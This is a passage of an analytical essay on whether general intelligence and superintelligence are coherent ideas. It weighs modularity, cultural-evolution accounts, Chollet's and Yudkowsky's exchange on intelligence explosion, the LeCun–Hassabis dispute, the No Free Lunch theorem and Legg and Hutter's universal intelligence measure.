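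Barrett and colleagues also question how anyone could identify a module from behaviour. Researchers modelled a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the lobster's stomach and found more than 400,000 ways to produce practically the same rhythm. If brains in general are like this, people could all reliably detect cheaters without sharing a particular circuit for it. Defenders can answer that a module is a type of information processing, whatever neurons carry it out, which protects the theory but makes modules harder to find.

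Egeland judges that supporters of massive modularity are no longer winning the debate, partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. That correlation is doubtful evidence against modularity. Steven Pinker, who belongs to the Santa Barbara school, compares the general factor *g*, which summarizes the correlation, to an overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, even though the two are separate parts.

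### Hanson's box of tools

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a position between the two camps. He compares the brain to the chemistry of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The spare enzymes take a lot of resources to make, but they can combine in new ways when conditions change. Similarly, in simulations of logic circuits, a random search finds useful new circuits much more easily when there are several times as many components as the task requires.

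Hanson proposes that the brain has an unusually large set of mental tools, along with simple ways to search for useful combinations of them. This search happens partly through evolution, partly as each person learns, and partly through culture, as people copy one another's methods. Someone learning chess might combine tools for recognising shapes, remembering places and guessing an opponent's intentions, though none of these tools evolved for chess.

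Hanson's proposal explains how a mind could have many specialists and still learn to do new things. It also fits the evidence that practice reduces the amount of brain a task uses and that some people manage surprisingly well after losing half their brain. But a general learning machine would probably show both patterns too. The two views differ over how much of the mind's ability comes from the tools and how much comes from the search. If the tools are very simple and the search is powerful, Hanson's account of the brain is hard to distinguish from Cannell's.

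### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Pinker thinks superintelligence is a confused idea because the mind is made of many mechanisms. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), Pinker defined intelligence as using information to reach a goal in some environment. Basketball tactics that are clever for a team that wants to win would be stupid for a team that wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets".

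Pinker added that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of, but the Legg–Hutter score does define it, even though nobody can calculate the score exactly. The basketball example also doesn't prove his point, because one good player can learn to win under many sets of rules.

Aaronson answered with an example that doesn't need any definition. He imagined a computer simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then imagined thousands of copies working with equally fast versions of other scientists and artists. He thought almost anyone would call such a group superintelligent.

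Pinker replied that Einstein was brilliant only at some things, citing Einstein's claim that only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much, since the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra detail doubles the number of theories to check, a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more details.

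Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for ignoring hopeless theories, so the calculation doesn't apply. This seems right. Pinker's better point is that science also has to wait for experiments, which would slow the simulated Einstein without making him less superintelligent.

The example also shows that Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow from his view of the mind. Even if Einstein's brain was a collection of modules, the simulation would run all of them a thousand times faster. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that a system greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and a large enough collection of modules could do that.

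In a later round of the debate, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and great strength in one body, he argued, but no single kind of physiology supplies them all. Aaronson replied that someone in the nineteenth century could have said the same about a device that plays music, keeps a calendar and does difficult calculations. Computers can do all three because a universal machine can run any program, though someone still has to write each program.

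Pinker then argued that superintelligence would be hard to build. He said that years of heavy investment had failed to solve driving, which is only one of the many tasks a superintelligence would have to master. His warning was reasonable in 2022, but he assumed that each task needs its own engineering project. He had also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show that it could. People now use language models for both, and the same model can also write software and prove theorems.

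### Many parts to build, and room to improve them

A more modest inference from modularity is that human-level machines will be hard to build because their builders would have to reproduce so many human abilities. Cosmides and colleagues wrote in 2010 that human intelligence was more powerful than machine intelligence because it included a large set of evolved specialists. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* similarly argues that AI researchers who try to solve real-world problems completely end up needing many different functions.

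Even so, having to build many parts would delay a machine mind more than prevent it. If a mind had 1,000 specialists and each took 100 person-years to build, 10,000 engineers could build them all in ten years, not counting the work of connecting them. They could leave some out, since a machine that discovers drugs doesn't need a specialist for choosing a mate. Training may also produce specialised circuits that nobody has to design. Hanson expects machines to improve fairly steadily as people collect more tools, with occasional jumps when a new tool makes an important job possible.

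Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much more dramatic conclusion from the brain's evolutionary history. If the mind is a patchwork of small changes, he argues, engineers who can start afresh should be able to do far better. Natural selection can't scrap a poor design and start again, because each small change has to be good enough at the time. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. An octopus's eye has its fibres behind those cells and has no blind spot.

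Aaronson made a related argument to Pinker. He saw no reason to think people are near the limit of what is possible, because natural selection never favored an understanding of algebraic number theory, and brains had to stay small and use little energy. The Wason task supports his argument. A few lines of code can choose the right cards for any rule, whether it concerns cassava or vowels, while most educated adults fail unless the rule is set in a suitable story. The evidence for specialists is therefore also evidence that people are poor at some very simple kinds of reasoning.

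The argument is much weaker for abilities that evolution has refined for a long time. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but people have been doing formal logic for less than three thousand. If the patchwork view is right, machines should overtake people easily at proofs but with much more difficulty at clearing a cluttered kitchen table. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to think that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how hard they would be to find.

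## The view that human ability comes from accumulated culture

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human ability comes less from individual brains than from the information people share in communities and across generations. Ants spread over most of the world by splitting into about 14,000 species, while humans did it as one species by inventing different technologies for different places, such as snow houses and kayaks for the Arctic.

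Cumulative culture can produce things that no single person could invent. Suppose one canoe builder in a thousand finds a small improvement in a lifetime. If nobody copies, each improvement dies with its inventor. But a community of 1,000 builders who copy the best canoes gains about one improvement per generation. After fifty generations, its canoes contain about fifty improvements, though hardly any builder found more than one. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues more generally that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can outdo a genius.

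### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross Australia from south to north. According to Henrich and McElreath in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, he left a base camp at Cooper's Creek with three other men, five loaded camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They reached the northern coast in eight weeks, ran short of food on the way back and began eating their animals. One man died. The other three reached the creek but couldn't carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest settlement.

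The Yandruwandha people lived well on the same creek. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, they gave the explorers fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Later the men fell out with their hosts and began to grind nardoo for themselves, but they grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that seem to have made it safe, including roasting and soaking. Burke and William Wills died in mid-1861. The third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

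In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) uses the case to question whether intelligence explains how people came to live in so many habitats. The explorers had every reason to think hard and had watched local people at work, but they still couldn't feed themselves. In *Culture*, Boyd gives a larger example. All 129 men of Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years.

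*The cultural evolution of technology* treats such disasters as an experiment that European explorers repeated many times. The experiment was poorly controlled, since Burke's men were exhausted before they tried nardoo, and Franklin's crew was far larger than the groups in which the Inuit usually hunted. The disasters show that a few intelligent adults cannot rebuild a culture in a few months, but not that human brains are ordinary. A chimpanzee could presumably live beside the Yandruwandha for years without learning to make the cakes.

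People can do better by copying a traditional method than by reasoning about it themselves. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking it for a long time and toasting it. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over years. A clever cook who skipped some steps would find that the food tasted fine and have no reason to connect an illness years later with the shortcut.

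### Are the tools of thought learned too?

Henrich thinks natural selection gave people special capacities for learning from one another, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people learn most of those capacities. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) distinguishes the mind's grist, meaning its beliefs and skills, from its mills, the mechanisms that process them. She argues that culture supplies many of the mills, including imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking, and she calls these cognitive gadgets.

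Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading, but practised readers have brain circuits dedicated to print. Some people lose the ability to read after a stroke but can still speak and write. This fits Cannell's point that brain damage can remove something a person has learned.

Imitation is more controversial. To copy a raised eyebrow, a baby has to connect the sight of the movement with the feeling of making it, without seeing its own eyebrows. Psychologists long believed that newborns could do this. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested more than 100 newborns on nine gestures and found no imitation of any of them. Heyes thinks babies learn the connections partly by watching adults copy them. Four-month-olds whose mothers often imitate their faces copy facial movements more, but the genes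 that mothers and babies share could also explain this.

The evidence about understanding other minds is better. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up using an early form of a new sign language, which had few signs for thinking and believing. Many of them failed to predict what a person with a false belief would do. They improved over the next couple of years, as they learned more of those signs.

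Heyes thinks babies start with some help from genetic evolution, which made people friendlier than other apes, drew their attention to faces and voices, and enlarged their general capacities for learning and self-control. On her account, general mechanisms then build specialised ones from what other people provide. If she is right, an adult mind can look like a collection of modules even though a general learner assembled it. Similarly, the biologist Eva Jablonka likened human cognition to a hand, which evolved for no single task, rather than to a Swiss army knife (reported in Shea, 2012, *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*).

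Critics accept parts of this. Morin, in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, objects that literacy did not spread through competition between groups, as Heyes says gadgets do. That is a problem for her history of the gadgets, but people could still learn them. Powell (2019), in *Imitation*, thinks babies come to imitate because it is useful in dealing with people, whether or not it helps them acquire knowledge. According to *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, most of the research behind the opposite view, that human minds evolved for culture, does not test cognitive mechanisms directly. That research therefore can't do much to settle the disagreement between Henrich and Heyes.

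### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

The best-known experiment on the cultural account compares small children with apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested what they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of human intelligence. If so, children too young for school should be far ahead of apes at social tasks and about level with them at physical ones. If people simply had more general intelligence, children should be ahead at both.

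The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on them over several days. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, dealt with space, quantities and causes. The social tasks dealt with communication, learning from a demonstration, and understanding what someone was looking at or trying to do.

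| Share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the averages make it look clearer than it is. Learning from a demonstration took up only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried once. Without that task, the children lead by about 73 percent to 67. Herrmann and colleagues note that the children did better on the causal tasks that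 didn't involve handling a tool. They allow that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), the psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object to the comparison because the groups differed in much more than species. The children had grown up in families, among people who point at things and hand them over. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and were 3 to 21 years old. In an earlier study, children did better than a group of apes at using a pointing finger to find hidden objects. But two of those apes had grown up in human surroundings, and when Leavens looked at their results separately, they had done about as well as the children.

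Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and the children were shyer of new people and objects than the apes were. The children also sat behind a plastic window, as some of the apes did, so the barrier did not always differ between the groups. But none of this compensates for the apes having grown up without pointing. If upbringing explains much of the gap, evolved social skills matter less than Herrmann and colleagues thought and learned ones matter more, which would weaken their hypothesis and support Heyes's.

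The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds on a comparable set of tasks. Either monkeys, ravens and apes are about equally intelligent, or tasks like these miss important differences between them. Toddlers also have years of brain growth ahead of them, so a tie with chimpanzees at two and a half can't show whether growth or culture puts adults so far ahead.

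### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used the cultural account to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is runaway self-improvement of the kind Yudkowsky described, in which each machine designs a better one. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and replied to it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

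Chollet, as Yudkowsky quotes him, argues that human intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a society. A human brain in an octopus might not survive a few days, because it is innately prepared for a body with hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and a gifted adult of today, born 10,000 years ago, would never have learned to read. Chollet concludes that the environment now limits human intelligence more than the brain does. He also argues that building an AI smarter than a person will take a whole civilisation, so one such AI could no more build its successor alone than one person could.

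He adds that civilisation has long been improving itself, with better tools helping to make better tools. Yet science advances at a roughly steady pace, he says, because each gain runs into some other bottleneck.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the same argument would seem to rule out human intelligence. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet humans became far more capable than they are. He accepts that a mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. An AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, which would hardly slow it down. Natural selection didn't favor minds that could develop alone, because children nearly always had people around them. The failure of children raised without company therefore doesn't show how much information other people supply.

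Yudkowsky also gives examples of one mind beating the combined efforts of many people. AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with only the rules of Go, surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game after three days of playing against itself. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because they can communicate only through slow speech and writing.

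The chess game is a weak example, since Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents. Chollet's last step has a worse problem, because his argument applies only to a brain in complete isolation, which nobody proposes to build. An AI that designs its successor wouldn't have to repeat what civilisation did. It would start with the textbooks, software and chip factories that civilisation had already produced, just as human engineers do.

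His point about bottlenecks is stronger. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy's growth has been closer to exponential than to linear. But he broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, and blames human bureaucracies. Discoveries may also get harder as the easy ones run out, which would slow machines too. Yudkowsky guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up their progress only fiftyfold, because experiments would hold them back. That would still fit a decade of research into about ten weeks.

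Chollet is still pursuing machines that improve. The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that learns from experience and adds to its own library of useful ideas.

### Pope on humanity's rapid rise

Evolution improved brains slowly for millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. This history can also seem to support the idea of a sharp left turn, a similar leap that some AI safety researchers expect in AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that culture explains the human leap and that this explanation doesn't apply to AI. In his account, everything an animal learned disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned.

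A rough calculation shows how much passing on learning could matter. If a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If only one ten-thousandth of those changes reached the next generation, that would still be about 120,000 changes for each step of evolution.

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

Culture would then advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, without any sudden improvement in the brain. The figures are guesses, and one step of learning isn't really equivalent to one step of evolution, but the gap is so large that even a hundredfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

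Pope says that AI developers do not lose learning the way evolution did. Nearly all of evolution's effort went into billions of short lives, and what was learned in each life was lost when it ended. Developers put most of their computing into one long training run and keep the result. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work would therefore bring a modest gain, far smaller than the human jump.

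Training on human text gives a model a large part of human culture at the start, so machines don't need to develop a culture of their own first.

Under Pope's explanation, human history gives much less reason to expect a sudden leap, though he acknowledges that one could still happen. AIs could speed up AI research or gather new data, for instance by running fast cycles of biological experiments. Developers may also still be throwing away some learning. A language model's connection strengths usually stay fixed while people use it, so much of what its copies work out in millions of conversations never becomes part of the model. Collecting and keeping that experience effectively might remove a bottleneck similar to the one that culture removed.

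### Culture as a brake and as an accelerator

If human ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, a better brain may not help much until it gets more data from the world. *Limits to Learning* argues this for both machines and people. It gives the example of the Moon landing, which engineers and astronauts achieved through years of failed rockets and simulator rehearsals rather than by reasoning it out in advance. On this account, AlphaGo Zero is a special case because a computer can play out any number of Go games perfectly, which nobody can do for a new drug or a war.

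How much the need to accumulate knowledge would slow a machine depends on what makes human culture slow. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, with four years of experiments and six of reading, thinking and arguing. A machine that did the six years' work a hundred times faster would finish the project in about four years and three weeks, only two and a half times as fast as people. It might finish sooner if it also chose its experiments better or ran more of them at once. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, so they would barely slow a machine there.

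Machines would also escape other delays that come from human biology. As Yudkowsky notes in his reply for MIRI, people can't copy and paste knowledge, so a scientist may spend twenty years reaching the frontier of one field and forty working there. A machine can study every field and pass everything on to its copies. According to Harvard Magazine, Henrich cites a burst of British innovation after the government made postage cheap in 1840, and studies that found more sophisticated fishing tools on larger Pacific islands. If communication and population size matter that much, millions of machines that share what they learn should accumulate knowledge very quickly. But larger islands may also have differed in trade or in what their people fished for, so the island studies can't be used to estimate how quickly.

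If Heyes is right that people learn some of their mental tools from one another, a model trained on human writing may learn those tools along with the facts. Text contains arguments, corrections and worked solutions, so a model can learn how people check a proof as well as which proofs they accept. But some skills were never written down. In 1860 no book explained how to prepare nardoo, so a model trained on every book in the world could not have helped Burke do it.

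A machine could therefore become superintelligent without a much better brain than a person's. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) separate intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from techne, the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. A modern engineer probably has much the same brain as a Stone Age hunter but far more techne. A machine with ordinary human intelligence and the techne of every profession would already exceed any single person across most fields, though it would have to make its own discoveries to go beyond what humanity as a whole knows.

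## Can any finite mind be general? The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said human intelligence is highly specialised, even though people think of themselves as general. In one of his examples, he said people are terrible at chess compared with machines, because good play means exploring a huge tree of moves and replies and people don't have enough memory for that.

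Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which in theory can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He accepted that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, doesn't play perfectly. He found it more remarkable that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

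LeCun set out his side two months later in a paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people have neither ability. On their account, people learn superbly within the tasks that evolution prepared them for, and feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots.

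They even deny that Carlsen is good at chess by any objective standard, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. But this shows only that people are weak at chess, and a general learner could be mediocre at everything. Legg and Hutter (2007) made a more useful comparison in *Universal Intelligence*. They wrote that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Kasparov was far more general than Deep Blue, even though he lost to it under the normal rules.

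### How many tasks fit in a brain

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument, based on counting possible tasks. Suppose a task consists of looking at *n* signals, each either on or off, and answering yes or no. Two signals can form four patterns: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A task fixes one answer for each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tasks. One is "yes if both signals are on" and another is "always yes". In general, there are 2^*n* patterns and 2^(2^*n*) tasks.

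| Signals | Patterns | Possible yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | a number with 309 digits |
| 1,000,000 | a number with 301,030 digits | 2 to the power of that number |

The last row matters because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. LeCun compares that row with a generous estimate of what a brain can store. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each needs 32 bits to describe, the whole brain needs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. Each setting performs at most one of the tasks, so the share of possible visual tasks that any human brain could perform is extremely close to zero.

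The arithmetic is correct, and far fewer than a million signals are enough to make the point. A memory that could hold any task on *n* signals would need a different setting for each task, which takes 2^*n* bits whatever the encoding. That is about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits for 51 signals, which is within LeCun's estimate of the brain's capacity, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for 52, which exceeds it. Even an eight-by-eight-pixel black-and-white icon has 64 signals, one for each pixel.

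But every physical machine fails the same test. A computer with a thousand times the brain's memory could handle only ten more signals, or 61. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could handle 265 signals, fewer than the 289 pixels in an icon 17 pixels square. The count shows that nothing finite is general in this sense, not that people are more specialised than machines.

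Nearly all of the tasks that don't fit are tasks nobody would ever assign. Their answers follow no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list every answer. Tasks that people can describe are much rarer. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, and a 500-page book about 12 million, so a book of that length could describe at most 2^12,000,000 different tasks. A brain with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits has room for a separate setting for each of them, though it might never find the right setting, and some tasks would take too long to carry out.

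The count also doesn't contradict Hassabis. Any finite list of answers is computable, so a machine with enough memory could store it. LeCun assumes a fixed amount of memory, while Hassabis lets it grow. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing complete, and reply that even if brains are, the important question is what they can do with finite memory, time and attention. Their objection is fair, because universality alone doesn't enable a machine to learn anything.

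Better evidence for blind spots would be a task that people can't learn even though it has plenty of structure. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same way and asks which photographs show a cat. A simple neural network that makes no assumptions about which pixels are neighbours learns this as well as it learns from normal photographs. A person would see only static, because human vision is specialised in a way a machine need not be: it relies heavily on nearby points belonging together. Still, a person with a computer might work out how to undo the shuffle, which would make the task easy.

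### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem. According to the 1996 version, which concerns learning from examples, if every possible yes-or-no task is equally likely, every learner averages 50 percent correct on cases it hasn't seen.

A small example shows why. A box has a lamp and three switches, which can be set in eight ways. Someone tries five of the settings and finds that the lamp is on when the first switch is up and off when it is down. In the three untried settings, the first switch is down, up and up, so the obvious guess is that the lamp will be off, on and on. A perverse learner guesses the opposite: on, off and off. The lamp could be on or off in each untried setting, which makes eight possible outcomes.

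| Lamp in the untried settings | Obvious guess, number right | Opposite guess, number right |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 1 | 2 |
| off, off, on | 2 | 1 |
| off, on, off | 2 | 1 |
| off, on, on | 3 | 0 |
| on, off, off | 0 | 3 |
| on, off, on | 1 | 2 |
| on, on, off | 1 | 2 |
| on, on, on | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other guess gives the same average. Whatever a learner predicts for one untried setting, the prediction is right in four of the eight rows, so the average score is half a point per setting, or one and a half points for all three. The proof works for any number of switches, and more experience doesn't improve predictions for the settings that remain untried.

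This argument depends on treating the eight rows as equally likely, as if a coin toss had decided what the lamp does in each setting. In a world like that, the past would be no guide to the future, so nobody could learn anything. The theorem is a good reason to think that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, but not that it needs different ones for chess, medicine and plumbing.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one assumption, a preference for simplicity, is useful in many fields. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the same program length *K* that determines AIXI's starting weights. A sequence of coin tosses almost never has a short program that produces it. For a random string of any length, the chance that such a program is at least 20 bits shorter than the string is less than one in 500,000.

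Real-world data are very different. To show this, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image collections and in tables from various fields. Recording a million yes-or-no labels directly takes a million bits. If a network predicts them with 90 percent accuracy and suitable confidence, a standard code can record them in about 470,000 bits for anyone who has the network. If describing the network takes another 100,000 bits, the total is 570,000, far below what random labels would need. The researchers got large savings on most of their data.

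They then trained networks designed for photographs on unrelated data, such as tables of advertising clicks and airline delays rearranged into small images. The networks learned from these too, and the researchers could prove limits on how badly the networks would do on new cases. GPT-3 favoured number sequences that simple formulas generate, and its larger versions favoured them more. Even untrained language models with random connection strengths had some preference for simple sequences.

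These results are about artificial networks, so they don't show that human brains work this way. But they do remove the theorem as an objection to general learners, human or artificial, and to the idea that one learner could perform many of the functions that evolutionary psychologists assign to separate modules.

A single system can also choose among specialists. It sets aside some of its examples, trains many different learners on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on those it set aside. Goldblum and colleagues point out that comparing more learners this way makes the winner's measured error rate only slightly less reliable. With 1,000 learners and 10,000 examples set aside, a standard formula gives 99 percent confidence that the winner's true error rate is at most 2.4 percentage points above the measured one. With a million learners, the margin rises only to about 3 points. Training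 so many learners would take a lot of computation, but nobody has to know in advance which specialist a problem needs.

### Superhuman without being general

Goldfeder and colleagues have more practical reasons to favour specialisation. They argue that a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks has almost no energy for each. That would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who has learned algebra doesn't start from nothing in physics. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. But when tasks compete for the same capacity, training on one can make a model worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer.

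They also draw on ecology, where a generalist organism has traits for many environments but never the ideal set for any of them. Humans are an awkward case for this argument because, as Henrich's comparison with ants highlights, they spread over most of the world as a single species.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded because its designers concentrated on that one problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it, unless it specialised internally. They count a model as internally specialised if it sends different inputs to different subsets of its connections, as some large models do. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they could describe any model that excelled at both jobs as a set of specialists. Such a model could still be a general learning system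 if one training procedure had produced all its parts.

LeCun still thinks machines can become superhuman. He and his co-authors want the field to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Their view that human intelligence is not very general supports this aim, because if people are good at only a small part of what is possible, machines have a lot of room to do better. Such a system could come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, although it might have to learn each skill when the need arose.

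Their definition has a weakness that they criticise in others. It covers tasks outside the human range only if those tasks have "utility", but they don't say how to decide which ones do. Somebody, presumably a human, still has to choose which tasks count.

LeCun's doubts are about timing and method. On the podcast he called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", and he doesn't think language models will lead to it. One of his reasons is that a language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and its errors accumulate. If each piece has a probability *e* of going wrong, then

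probability that all *n* pieces are right = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With one error per thousand pieces, a text of 1,000 pieces is perfect 37 percent of the time, and a text of 10,000 pieces almost never. But the formula applies only if errors are independent and permanent, and a model that can test its work can fix its errors. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten pieces per line, even one uncorrected error per 100,000 pieces would leave about a one in five billion trillion chance of a flawless result. Software can work without being flawless, but a model that could never correct itself would have made little progress. This part of LeCun's case looks weak now, though his view of human intelligence doesn't depend on it.

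### A scale with room above people

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, an idea from the paper that compared Kasparov with Deep Blue. In it, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

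An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Games, puzzles and jobs can all take this form. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will eventually notice.

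There are infinitely many computable environments, so a plain average over them is impossible. Legg and Hutter instead add up an agent's expected rewards using AIXI's starting weights, 2^(−*K*), and require that no environment give more than 1 in total reward. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They reason that an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, so it should score higher on the test for expecting them.

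A toy version with three environments shows the effect. The specialist earns all of the available reward in the most complex environment and none in the other two, while the learner earns half of it in all three.

| Length of program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 0.001 | 0.079 |

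The learner scores about 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. They rank programs that remember more or look further ahead above the crude one. Looking ahead matters in an environment they model on a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom and none for climbing, but sliding down gives sixteen times the reward that resting would give on the same turn. A program that considers only the next reward would never climb.

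AIXI is at the top of this ranking, but Legg and Hutter are unsure where people belong. They expect people to do well in very simple environments. However, much of the brain is set up to process signals from human senses, which makes it "quite specialised", and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was closer to LeCun than to Hassabis on this point.

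The measure gives a definite meaning to the claim that something could be more intelligent than people, but nobody can say how much more intelligent. The measure depends on *K*, which is not computable, so nobody can calculate a person's score or a machine's. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward.

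The weights are also open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess would be very short. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference between reasonable languages is small, but shortening the program by just 20 bits would give chess about a million times as much weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

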